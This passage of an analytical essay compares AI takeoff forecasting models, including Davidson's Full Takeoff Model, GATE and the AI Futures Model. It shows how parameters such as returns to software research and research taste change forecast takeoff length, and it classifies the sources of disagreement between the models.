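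The ceiling appears to affect the predicted duration more than it should because of the mismatch in how the model converts years into doublings. If the model used eight doublings a year instead of four, three years of progress would take 8.5 months under the seven-year ceiling instead of two and a half years.

A heavy parallel penalty can slow a software explosion a lot. The penalty ranks third in importance in the Full Takeoff Model but seems almost irrelevant in Davidson and Houlden's model, where it forms part of p, because of how they set up the inputs. It has its largest effect on the jump at the start, when 30 AIs replace each researcher, but they choose the size of that jump separately. They also hold r fixed when they change p. If they kept β at 0.25 instead, halving p would also halve r, and three years of progress would take more than four years instead of about nine months.

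### What moves GATE and the AI Futures Model

*GATE* lets users change settings such as the returns to research, the cost of rapid expansion, the limits on hardware and the compute needed for full automation. The runs that Potlogea and Ho describe concern investment and economic growth more than the length of a takeoff. Faster output growth doesn't necessarily mean a shorter run-up to full automation, so these results can't be compared with Davidson's ranking.

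In the AI Futures Model, the time horizon strongly affects when takeoff starts. Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder was 2034 with a steady trend, but AI Futures Project found that it moved to 2030 if the horizon kept doubling about every four months, as it had recently.

How long takeoff lasts depends more on b, the ratio between successive doubling times of research speed. Suppose research speed has to double ten times and research taste is the only thing improving:

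| Settings | b | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's median, December 2025 | 1.2 | 26 months |
| Lifland's later values for taste | 1.06 | 13 months |
| Kokotajlo's later value for taste | 0.89 | 6 months |
| AI 2027's median | 0.7 | 3 months |

The two middle rows use Lifland's December setting for how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the full model, more chips and better coding would shorten the slow cases. Even so, replacing Lifland's December estimate of how fast taste improves with Kokotajlo's later one makes this part of the takeoff four times as fast.

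In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about parameter values, and that he expected little such evidence within a year. The first claim is right about GATE, which lacks the software loop, because changing parameter values can't add it. It is less convincing for models that include the loop, where a moderate change in one parameter can move the forecast from months to years.

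### Four kinds of disagreement

Some of these differences are only about what to measure, and forecasters could remove them by measuring takeoff between the same two levels of AI ability. Structural differences arise when a model leaves something out, and a modeller can test their effect by adding it. Outdated inputs can be replaced with newer data, most of which already exist. Only the last group of differences in the table requires research that nobody has yet done well enough to resolve them.

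| Kind of disagreement | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Davidson's forecast to human-level AI, or from there to superintelligence | 3 years or less than 1 |
| Definitions | Full Takeoff Model for the whole economy, or for research tasks | 2.9 or 4.3 years |
| Structure | Illustrative law at r = 0.5, slow start, with fixed or growing chips | 16.7 or 3.3 years |
| Structure | Full Takeoff Model without or with AI's help | 14 or 5 years |
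| Outdated inputs | Date of full automation in the Full Takeoff Model | About 2040 or about 2030 |
| Outdated inputs | Time from wake-up to full automation in the same model | 4 years or 2 to 3 |
| Empirical dispute | Returns to software research of 0.6 or 2.4, fixed chips | 49 years or 3.4 months |
| Empirical dispute | Initial speed-up of 2 or 32 times, fixed chips | 3.3 years or 2.5 months |
| Empirical dispute | Spread between easy and hard tasks, METR's model or Davidson's | 6.7 or 3.6 years |

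Outdated inputs have changed the expected date of takeoff much more than its length. The empirical disputes have the largest effects on length, especially the dispute over returns to software research. The effects can't be added together because each depends on the others. For example, in the illustrative law with a slow start, a growing chip supply shortens takeoff by 13 years if r is 0.5 but by only one year if r is 3. The importance of a model's structure therefore depends on the value of r, which researchers still dispute.
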